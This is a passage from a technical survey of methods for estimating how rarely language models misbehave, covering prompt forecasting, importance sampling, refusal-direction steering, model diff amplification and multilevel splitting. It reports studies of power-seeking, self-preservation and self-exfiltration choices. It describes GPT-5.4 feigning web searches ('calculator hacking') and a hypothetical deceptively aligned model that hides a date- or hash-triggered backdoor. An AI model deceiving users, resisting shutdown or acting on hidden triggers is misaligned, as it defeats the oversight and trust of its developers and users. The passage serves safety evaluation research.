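The formula printed in the paper has log n − b instead, apparently a slip in the sign. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, who tested the method again, give the version with the plus sign. Converting the score back into a probability, with −log p = exp(−ψ), gives

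−log Q(n) = exp((log n + b)/a) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has gone from 4 to 3, a drop of a quarter. The forecast repeats that drop at every further step:

| Share of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
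|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.1% | 3 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.25 | 0.0056 |
| Top 0.001% | 1.69 | 0.02 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts, and found none that made the model misbehave in more than about one in 1,000 answers, should therefore expect one prompt in 100,000 to make it misbehave in about one in 50 answers. The example also confirms the sign. Here a is about −8 and b is about −22.4. With these values, the printed formula would put the top 1% at 0.97, but the line was drawn through 0.0001.

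### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract harmful information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now several generations old. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the results for up to 90,000 prompts, or 500,000 for the total risk.

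They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical prompts. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
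| Misuse: chance of any hit, with one answer per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but 72% of them were within a factor of ten. A minority that missed by about three orders of magnitude or more must therefore account for much of the average. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

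In most of the misuse tests, the behavior being measured was the model producing one exact sentence containing harmful information. A computer can calculate the probability of a given sentence without sampling, but a model can convey the same information in many other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. Their estimates of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Using the highest value seen in the test as the estimate would have given an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude.

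The test of misaligned choices used 107 questions with two possible answers: 41 about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about self-exfiltration, which means a model copying its own weights or important information outside its developer's control. One question asked whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown. The test varied the system prompt, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions that told the model to act as, say, a sales or medical assistant. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

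The errors in the highest elicitation probability are tiny partly because many of the cases were easy, with some system prompt in the test already pushing the probability past 50%. Without those cases, the straight line's error was 0.19 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was 0.28. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The straight line had a much clearer advantage in predicting the share of system prompts that would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, where it was off by a factor of about 11 and the baseline by a factor of more than 10,000.

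These results are also the closest to the misbehavior that interests people who build model organisms, but they are the least realistic. Each question gives the model two answers, one of them misaligned, so it only has to pick a letter. This doesn't show whether the same model would ever resist a shutdown unprompted during real work. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same generator, so the forecasts were not tested on a new kind of prompt.

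### Newer forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method fails when deployment includes a kind of prompt that was missing from the test. The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will turn out worst. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it better would not help.

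They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. The behavior was a mild one, beginning an answer with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest probability was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, with no clear trend by model size. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original method because the tests used only 44 prompts and the factors come from the least favorable deployment sizes. Still, Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low, so whether the method overestimates or underestimates evidently depends on the prompts and the behavior.

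Angell and colleagues avoided the straight line altogether. They pooled their 7,725 paraphrases, estimated the rate for each, and used 30% of them to predict the worst rate among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with rates at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions were close, but this method can't forecast a rate higher than any in the test. And if the researchers split the pool by individual paraphrase, as their description suggests, most of the "unseen" prompts just reworded requests that the test had already covered.

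The most realistic forecasts come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last answer from each, and had a newer model write a replacement. They did this for GPT-5 and three of its successors, up to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations. Other models then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After each release, the same graders measured how often the misbehavior occurred in actual use.

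The forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, but it was more accurate for behaviors whose rates had changed by half or more.

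The actual rates matter more than the forecasts to the dispute over tendencies. Calculator hacking occurred in about one in 2,800 answers, in ordinary conversations where nobody was trying to provoke it. This small deception came from a model that had been through a leading company's safety training. So some misbehavior that repeated sampling would find occurs on prompts that people really send. This method can't find much rarer and more serious failures. The researchers note that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

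### What this means for choosing prompts

In all these results, hits are concentrated in a small share of prompts. If the line in the worked example described all of a set of 100,000 prompts, not just the worst ones, then by a rough calculation the top 1% of prompts would produce about 70% of the hits, and the top 0.1% nearly 40%.

The number of misaligned outputs a researcher would get from ten million samples depends on which prompts they use. Drawing 100 samples from every prompt would give about 80 misaligned outputs. Sampling only the 1,000 prompts that produce them most often would give about 5,400. Sampling only the prompt with the highest rate would give about 200,000, but they would all be answers to the same question.

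Finding the worst prompts also takes samples, so Jones and colleagues suggest giving up early on prompts that look unpromising. They also used their forecasts to decide whether a cheap model should write many prompts or an expensive model should write fewer. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

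Hard prompts can increase the yield enormously. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that have made earlier models misbehave, and Williams and colleagues report how GPT-5.4 did on these and in ordinary use:

| Type of disallowed content | Hard prompts | Ordinary use, per 100,000 answers | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
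| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |

Collecting violent outputs would take about 1,200 times as many samples from ordinary conversations as from the hard prompts. However, prompts that exposed an old model's weaknesses may not expose a new model's. As the last row shows, GPT-5.4 had stopped misbehaving on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but it still produced such content about once in 9,000 ordinary answers.

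The ratios also vary by a factor of 20 between types of content, so a collection built from hard prompts would have a different mix of misbehavior from the one users encounter. Estimated probabilities can also depend on how the prompts are generated. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts. They measured how often various models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave extremely long answers, and for the ten open models they also measured repetition. Using a different second model changed the prompts, which substantially changed the estimated probabilities.

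A researcher who samples some prompts more heavily than others can partly correct the distortion by weighting each misaligned output. The weight is how common the output's prompt is in real use, divided by the number of samples drawn from that prompt. The weighted collection then represents the misbehavior that users would see. The correction is noisy if a common prompt has produced only one or two misaligned outputs, since those few will have most of the weight. It cannot account for prompts that the researcher never sampled.

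The choice of prompt also affects how much selection went into finding a misaligned output. If one in 50 samples on a prompt is misaligned, filtering for those samples applies only about 5.6 bits of selection, so the behavior looks close to normal for the model. But if the researcher searched 100,000 prompts to find that one, the search may have added up to 16.6 bits. Anyone who reports the rate on a chosen prompt as evidence of a tendency should therefore also report how many prompts they tried.

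## Estimating how rare an output is for a given prompt

The simplest way to estimate a behavior rate is to draw N outputs for the prompt, count the hits and divide by N. The count varies from run to run. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of hits, which is Np on average. Ten hits give a relative error of about 32%, and a hundred hits give 10%. Measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million samples. With ten hits in 10,000 samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 1.8 hits per 1,000 samples.

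The rule for when to stop sampling also affects the estimate. If a researcher samples until the first hit and reports one divided by the number of draws, the estimate averages about p · ln(1/p), where p is the true rate. This is almost 14 times too high when p is one in a million, because a few lucky early hits dominate the average. The researcher can avoid this bias by fixing the number of draws in advance, or by sampling until m hits have appeared, with m at least 2, and reporting (m − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the total number of draws.

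### When no hit turns up

If N samples contain no hit, the estimate is zero, which is almost certainly wrong because softmax gives every output some probability. The samples do provide an upper limit. At a rate of p, the chance of seeing no hits is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If N samples produce no hits, the rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, but there is no lower limit. For example, a million samples without a hit are compatible with a rate of one in a million or one in a trillion.

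Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give an example from computer security in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. A program often has to check whether a user's secret token matches the expected one. An ordinary equality test can stop at the first character that differs, so its running time can reveal how much of a guess was right. A safer function takes the same time for every guess. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write the safer function and counted how often it wrote the ordinary test instead. Two thousand samples from the model typically contained no such failures, whether they were drawn before or after fine-tuning.

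Observing no failures from either model doesn't show that their failure rates are zero. By the 3/N rule, each model could still fail as often as once in about 670 samples. The two results also can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand samples to establish that it had made failures rarer.

Safety evaluations of leading models also report zero failures. One study of a model trained against scheming found no instance of a particular failure in 2,800 runs, which puts the rate below about one in 930. OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 0.17% of about 100,000 answers from its o1 model. Those roughly 170 flagged answers are enough to estimate the flagged rate to within about 8% of its value.

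### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets more hits by drawing from an altered model, the proposal model, which misbehaves often. It then corrects for the alteration. Write p(y) for the probability of an output under the original model and q(y) for its probability under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the behavior rate unchanged:

p(S) = Σ p(y) · 1[y ∈ S] = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · 1[y ∈ S]

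The last expression is an average over draws from q, so a researcher can estimate it by sampling N outputs from q, counting each hit as w(y) = p(y)/q(y) and each miss as zero, and dividing the total by N. If half the draws are hits and each has a weight of 0.0002, the estimated rate is one in 10,000.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly p(S), as long as the proposal can produce every hit that the original model can. The weights require the probability of each output under both models, which is a product over tokens:

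w(y) = Π p(yₜ | earlier tokens) / q(yₜ | earlier tokens)

Small differences accumulate in this product. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token output 5% more probability than the proposal does, the weight is about 17,000, and that one output can outweigh all the others in the batch.

### Why the posterior is the ideal proposal

Suppose the proposal is the posterior, p(y | S) = p(y)/p(S) for every y in S. Every draw is then a hit, and every hit has the weight

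p(y) / [p(y)/p(S)] = p(S)

A single draw would give the exact rate. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because computing the weight requires p(S), the number that the researcher is trying to find. It does show what a proposal should aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of importance sampling into two parts. With r for the share of the proposal's outputs that are hits,

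(relative error)² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term is large when hits are scarce. In the second, χ² is the chi-square divergence, which measures how unevenly the proposal's hits represent those of the original model. It is zero when the hits follow the posterior exactly. The following made-up cases, all with 1,000 samples, show how the two terms trade off:

| Proposal | Share of hits, r | χ² | Relative error |
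|---|---|---|---|
| The original model, at a rate of one in a million | 0.000001 | 0 | 3,200% |
| Frequent hits, very unevenly represented | 0.9 | 100 | 33% |
| Occasional hits, fairly evenly represented | 0.05 | 1 | 20% |
| Hits in half the draws, evenly represented | 0.5 | 0 | 3% |
| The posterior | 1 | 0 | 0% |

A proposal that misbehaves in one output out of 20 can thus be better than one that misbehaves nearly all the time.

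Estimating the rate well and collecting good training data are nearly the same problem. Resampling a proposal's hits in proportion to their weights approximates drawing from the posterior. The effective sample size is roughly the number of hits divided by 1 + χ², so a thousand hits with a χ² of 100 are equivalent to about ten exact draws, even if they look varied.

χ² can't be estimated reliably from a single batch. For example, a model might call the user a fool once in 100,000 answers and a clown once in a million, while an altered model says "clown" in half its answers but "fool" only once in ten million. A thousand samples from the altered model will almost always contain about 500 clowns and no fools, giving an estimate of one in a million, which is eleven times too low. All the weights will be equal, so the estimate will look excellent. About one such batch in 10,000 will contain a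 "fool" with a weight of 100, which raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimates average to the correct value over all batches, even though nearly every one is wrong. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage and warn that the observed weights can't rule it out.

### Steering a model toward misbehavior

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. For harmful requests, they rely on earlier work that linked refusal to a single direction in the space of activations. They average the activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, take the difference, and choose the layer and token position where removing this direction makes the model comply without affecting its answers to harmless instructions much. If r is the direction, scaled to length one, and h is an activation, the steered model uses

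h − λ(r · h)r

in place of h, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the refusal direction is gone entirely. For sycophancy and hallucination, the researchers instead add a direction, which they compute by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't.

Strong steering produces more hits, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model. Two adjustments bring it back. In mixing, the sampler draws each token from a blend,

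(1 − α) · q + α · p

where q is the steered model and p is the original. No token's ratio p/q can then exceed 1/α. In switching, the steered model writes only the first t tokens and the original model writes the rest. The later tokens have a ratio of exactly one, so they drop out of the weight. With both adjustments, an output's weight is at most (1/α)^t, which is 1,024 if α is 0.5 and the switch comes after ten tokens. Switching should work best when an answer's opening words decide whether it will be harmful, as they often do when a model either refuses or begins to help.

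This leaves three settings to choose: the steering strength, the blend and the switching point. The researchers draw a pilot batch with random settings and have a judge mark the hits. They then look for the combination of settings that gives those hits the highest importance-weighted average log-probability. This approach, called the cross-entropy method, approximately minimizes the KL divergence from the posterior to the proposal. Testing each combination requires no new samples, because the researchers only recalculate the probabilities of existing outputs. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the harmful requests and used the best combination for all of them.

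With 1,000 samples per request, most of the method's estimates agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of containing the rare output.

The comparison can't verify rates much below one in 10,000, because its reference is 10,000 direct samples. The researchers left out requests with a direct count of zero, which are the rarest cases.

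Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only query. It also requires a direction that produces the right misbehavior. A direction for refusal is well known, but a researcher studying a new kind of deception would first need examples of it to compute a direction.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

Two versions of the same model provide another way to make a behavior common. In August 2025, Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed exaggerating whatever a round of training had changed. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. At each token, the sampler computes the logits before and after the training and combines them:

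amplified = after + α · (after − before)

If the training doubled the odds of one token relative to another, amplification doubles them again at α = 1 and multiplies them by eight at α = 3.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 samples. With α at 0.3, the amplified version did so about once in 30. In another test, they tracked a small model, OLMo 2 1B, through reinforcement learning. By the end of training, it complied with one harmful request once in 100 samples. At 5% of the way through training, it had refused the request in all 50,000 samples, but its amplified version complied once in 25.

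The amplified rate gives little information about the original one. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find rare behaviors and warns that it would overestimate how common they are. The original rates in these two tests aren't quite the models' own either, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p truncation. The amplified outputs are still useful as examples and can help in deciding what to look for in ordinary samples.

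Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, uses a similar combination of logits to estimate the rate. It blends the logits of the model under study with those of a less safe variant in varying proportions. The researcher measures how often each of several blends misbehaves, then plots the logarithm of that rate against the proportion. Below a rate of about 50%, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which the researcher extends to the original model. If three evenly spaced blends misbehave at rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and the original model is two steps further along, the estimate is one in 100,000.

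Logit path extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B and a variant with its refusal direction removed. The task was to take harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 samples. Logit path extrapolation matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling.

That test measures how well a method sorts requests into two groups, so a method could get every rate wrong by a factor of ten and still score perfectly. The comparison also used a basic version of importance sampling that drew directly from the altered variant, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights from becoming extreme.

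### Estimating the rate from one amplified batch

The method of Reichherzer and colleagues, ALE, reads both the rate and the slope of the line from a single batch of outputs. In their example, the base model M sometimes writes the insecure comparison and the fine-tuned model N rarely does. They define a family of models by

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α · d(u) − log Z_α, where d(u) = log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)

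for each possible next token u, given the text so far. Z_α is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. At α = 0 this is the base model and at α = −1 it is the fine-tuned one. Positive values push the model past the base in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning halved the odds of an insecure token relative to a secure one, then at α = 4.5 those odds are about 23 times what they were in the base model. Statisticians call this a tilted distribution.

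The researchers first choose how strongly to amplify the model. Too little amplification produces hardly any failures to count, but too much makes nearly every output a failure, so the curve flattens near 100% and a line extrapolated from there gives a wrong estimate. To find a suitable strength, they draw 128 outputs at each of a range of values of α and compute the KL divergence of the amplified model from the base model, which doesn't require a judge.

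This works because, if amplification changed only how often the model failed and not which failures or successes it wrote, the divergence would rise with the failure rate and level off at −log p(S), the distance from the base model to its posterior. In practice, amplification also changes which failures the model writes, so the plateau is an unreliable measure of the base model's failure rate. The shape of the curve still shows well enough where the logarithm of the failure rate rises steadily. The researchers choose the upper end of that range, α = 4.5 in the example.

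They then draw 1,024 fresh outputs at that point and have the judge mark the failures. In the example there were 124, a rate of about 12%. To draw a line through a single point they also need its slope, and they get this from the failures themselves. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs:

P(α) = Σ p_α(y) over y in S

Differentiating both sides and dividing by P(α) gives

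d log P/dα = average of [d log p_α(y)/dα] over sampled failures

when the number of samples is large. The quantity in brackets is the output's score. It measures how quickly that exact text becomes more likely as amplification increases. A computer can calculate it token by token, as d for the token that the model wrote minus the average of d over all the tokens that it might have written there. The estimated rate at any other setting β is then

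P(β) ≈ P(α) · exp[(β − α) · slope]

If the slope in the example were 1.8, the base model's rate would be about 37 in a million and the fine-tuned model's about 6 in a million. A 10% error in the slope would change the base model's estimate by a factor of 2.2 and the fine-tuned model's by a factor of 2.7, so the method is suitable when errors of that size are acceptable.

The researchers also measured 41 of the rates by direct counting, and 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The method worked for rates as low as about one in 100,000, using about 1,000 judged samples. When the researchers used the same number of judged samples for direct counting on 49 of their short coding targets, 30 targets produced no failures. Logit path extrapolation, with four points and 1,024 judged samples in total, was typically off by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for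 ALE on the same targets.

The figure of 1,000 leaves out the scan. Counting every output, ALE drew about 3,600 samples per case on the short expressions. The method therefore helps most when judging takes a lot of work, for example when a human has to read each output. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and from short pieces of code. Direct counting had found at least five failures for each of the 41 rates, so nobody has tested the method on much rarer failures.

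ALE needs the complete next-token probabilities of two models that share a vocabulary, and one model must fail more often than the other. Developers have these probabilities for successive versions of their own models, and anyone can get them for some open models. If no round of training has made a behavior more or less common, ALE has no relevant difference between models to amplify.

### When the altered model misbehaves differently

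All these methods study failures of an altered model and draw conclusions about the original. Reichherzer and colleagues measured how much the two models' failures overlapped in a harder test, in which the model wrote whole functions and could fail in several ways. They define coverage as the share of failures sampled directly from the original model whose exact program also appeared among the altered model's failures. The table gives some of their results, with each estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 means the two are equal. Reweighting means importance sampling on the same batch.

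| Directly counted failures per 10,000 | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 72 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting was the more accurate method where coverage was nearly complete, but where coverage was zero, it produced one estimate that was 77 times too low and another that was 11 times too high. Importance sampling can only reweight failures that appear in the sample, and an unusual one can dominate the total.

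Extrapolation did better in those cases, although the slope came from failures that the target model didn't write. An extrapolated rate can be accurate even when the sampled failures are useless as examples of the target's behavior, so its accuracy doesn't show that the amplified outputs are representative enough to use as training data. Extrapolation can also get the rate wrong, as it did in the estimate that was eight times too low. If amplification raises the rate of one kind of failure and leaves a more common kind unchanged, the extrapolated line will follow the amplified kind.

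In the second and third rows, the task was to convert a file from one format to another without letting a malicious file run code. Every failure in the direct counts for those rows loaded the file the safe way but left one type of error uncaught, so it failed the security test without doing anything demonstrably unsafe. Direct samples revealed this, whereas the amplified batches contained hardly any such programs.

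More amplification can make the mismatch worse without warning. In a separate experiment, the researchers moved the sampling point steadily further from the target. At two units beyond the chosen point, all 35 reweighted estimates were within a factor of three. At three units, the typical error had hardly changed, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single text had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at two units, and the new batch did not include it.

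A partial safeguard is to use several proposals that were altered in different ways and compare the failures they produce. Another is to collect at least a few failures by sampling the original model directly, then check whether similar outputs appear in the altered model's batch. When direct sampling finds too few failures for this check, agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because different alterations may miss the same kind of failure.

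### Markov chains over whole outputs

Some methods sample from the original model and use their effort more selectively. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow one from statistical physics. It needs a graded score φ(y) for each complete output, and it aims to sample from

p_λ(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(−λφ(y))

A negative λ makes high scores more common. The result is a tilted distribution like the one in ALE, but the tilt applies to whole outputs instead of individual tokens. Two outputs with the same score keep their relative probabilities, which prevents much of the distortion that steering causes.

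No model can write text from this distribution directly, so the researchers use a Markov chain, in which each output is a modification of the last. The sampler cuts the current output at some position, has the model write a new ending, and decides whether to keep the result. If the original model writes the ending, the token probabilities cancel out of the decision. The sampler always accepts a change that moves the score φ in the desired direction, and it accepts any other change with probability e^(−λ·change in φ). After many steps, the outputs follow the tilted distribution. The researchers run chains at several values of λ and combine them to recover the probabilities under the original model.

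The researchers tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They had it continue an opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens and scored the text with a readability index, which rises with the age needed to read it. Direct sampling of about four million stories found few or no examples at the extremes. With a similar number of generated tokens, the chains produced estimates for texts that were orders of magnitude rarer. When the researchers doubled the length of the chains, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by about their own size, so those are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

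Many of the extreme texts had very high readability scores because they repeated a syllable dozens of times to form a single very long word, not because the prose was sophisticated.

The method needs only completions, so it can work on a model available through an ordinary API, if the API can continue a partly written answer. It mainly needs a score that changes gradually, because with a yes-or-no filter every miss scores the same and the chain gets no guidance toward a hit. The chain can also get stuck on one kind of hit and never reach another, since most new endings are small variations on the current text. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities and got no hits for those rarer than about one in 100,000.

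### Splitting promising outputs

Another approach breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, and so on for a score s, up to the one that defines the behavior:

p(S) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) · …

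If each of six thresholds keeps one in ten of the outputs that passed the previous one, one in a million outputs passes all six. The sampler discards the outputs below the first threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies at random so that they differ, and repeats this at the next threshold. In the ideal case, 1,000 samples at each of the six levels would estimate a one-in-a-million rate with a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling with the same 6,000 draws would have a 0.6% chance of finding even one such output. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies this idea to models that a researcher can only query, and uses random prompts instead of random outputs.

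Splitting can also take place while the model is still writing. *Sequential Monte Carlo* is the general name for methods that extend many partial samples side by side, copying the promising ones and dropping others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) adapts it to behaviors that a filter can judge only at the end. To sample from the posterior, the partial outputs at each stage have to follow the posterior too:

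p(first t tokens | S) ∝ p(first t tokens) · P(S | first t tokens)

The last factor is the chance that an output with this beginning will end as a hit. A "twist function" estimates this chance, and the sampler uses the estimate to decide which beginnings to copy. Computing the chance exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. As Yang and colleagues note, the chance before the first token is p(S), so an exact twist function would already give the answer. In practice a researcher has to train one, and for a yes-or-no behavior the training requires examples of hits. A function trained on one kind of hit will give higher estimates for beginnings that lead to that kind, so the sampler may drop beginnings that lead to other kinds.

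The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training. It starts, say, 1,000 outputs, each with a weight of 0.001, and extends them all with the original model. At certain points it sorts the partial outputs into groups by a signal such as the model's internal activations. It then gives each group the same number of outputs by copying some at random and dropping others, without changing the group's total weight.

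Suppose 990 outputs are in an ordinary group and 10 are in a promising one. After the adjustment, each group has 500. Each ordinary output now has a weight of 0.00198, and each promising one has a weight of 0.00002. If five promising outputs end as hits and no ordinary ones do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

This estimate is provably unbiased for any choice of signal. In experiments on safety-related behaviors with small and large models, it was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. Because the outputs come from the original model, a researcher can also apply a different filter to the same batch and get an unbiased estimate for another behavior.

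An uninformative signal makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them. If it put every partial output in one group, the random copying would only add noise, and direct sampling would be better. The most useful signals require access to the model's activations, although a score for partial text can also work. Copying is also a drawback for training data, because fifty rare outputs that share an opening show much less of the model's range than fifty sampled independently.

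When judging how much selection a filter has done, a researcher can usually tolerate an error of a factor of three, since it changes −log₂ p(S) by only about 1.6 bits. The true value for a behavior estimated at 20 bits would then lie between 18.4 and 21.6 bits. An estimate of p(S) that is 77 times too low, like the worst one in the table of whole functions, would add 6.3 bits of apparent selection and make the behavior seem much less likely under the model than it is.

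## Estimating a rate when no example can be found

Most of the methods above keep the prompt fixed and randomize only the sampling, so they can't measure misbehavior that depends on something no researcher has thought to put in a prompt. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that checks every input for clues about the current year. The model behaves as its developers want while the year seems to be earlier than 2032, but does something completely different once it seems to be 2032 or later. This is a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only when it finds them.

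A researcher could sample this model a billion times on present-day prompts and get no misaligned outputs. The researcher would then have nothing to fine-tune on, and the model could still have a misaligned tendency that these prompts don't bring out.

The researcher could try to write the trigger instead. Changing the dates on newspaper articles might not be enough, because a capable model could detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. Some triggers can't be found by searching at all. For example, a model might misbehave only on inputs whose cryptographic hash starts with a long run of zeros. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled string that is quick to compute but practically impossible to work backward from, so the researcher would have no practical way to construct such an input.

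The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* proposes estimating the probability of such behavior anyway. The center, a nonprofit where Hilton works, assumes a deterministic model M, which always gives the same output for the same input. Chance enters only through the input x, which the researcher draws from some distribution D. If C is a test that returns 1 when an output shows the behavior, the quantity to estimate is

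Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

According to Hilton, it makes little difference whether the model is deterministic, because the sampler's random numbers could count as part of the input.

The researcher now needs only a distribution wide enough to include the trigger, such as articles with randomly chosen presidents and other details. Suppose the model misbehaves when three details all look right, and each detail looks right in one of every 1,000 random articles. All three will look right in about one article in a billion. But if three neurons inside the model each detect one detail, each neuron will fire about ten times over 10,000 articles. Multiplying the three firing rates gives one in a billion, even though no article has triggered the behavior. The multiplication is valid only if the three details vary independently.

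This kind of estimate is mainly useful as a warning that some path to the behavior exists. It doesn't measure how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, because it depends on how the researcher wrote the articles, and in 2032 the same behavior could occur all the time. The test C has to count only behavior that the model couldn't produce by accident, or ordinary mistakes would also raise the estimate.

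### A test on small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried several estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The behavior was simply that the model's most likely next token was one particular target token, such as "tree". The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, English words and Spanish words. They drew the token at each position independently, so most inputs were gibberish.

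To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, usually 256 tokens for each combination of model and distribution. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. If a token's probability is one in a million, 65,536 random inputs have only a 6% chance of producing it even once.

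### Searching for inputs

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of outputs, drawing them from a distribution that makes the target token more common.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) alters each position separately. For a given input, the gradient of the target's logit approximates how much that logit would change if a different token stood at each position. Averaging these gradients over many inputs gives a score s_i(x) for having token x at position i. If p_i is the original distribution at that position, the new one is

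q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) · exp(s_i(x)/T)

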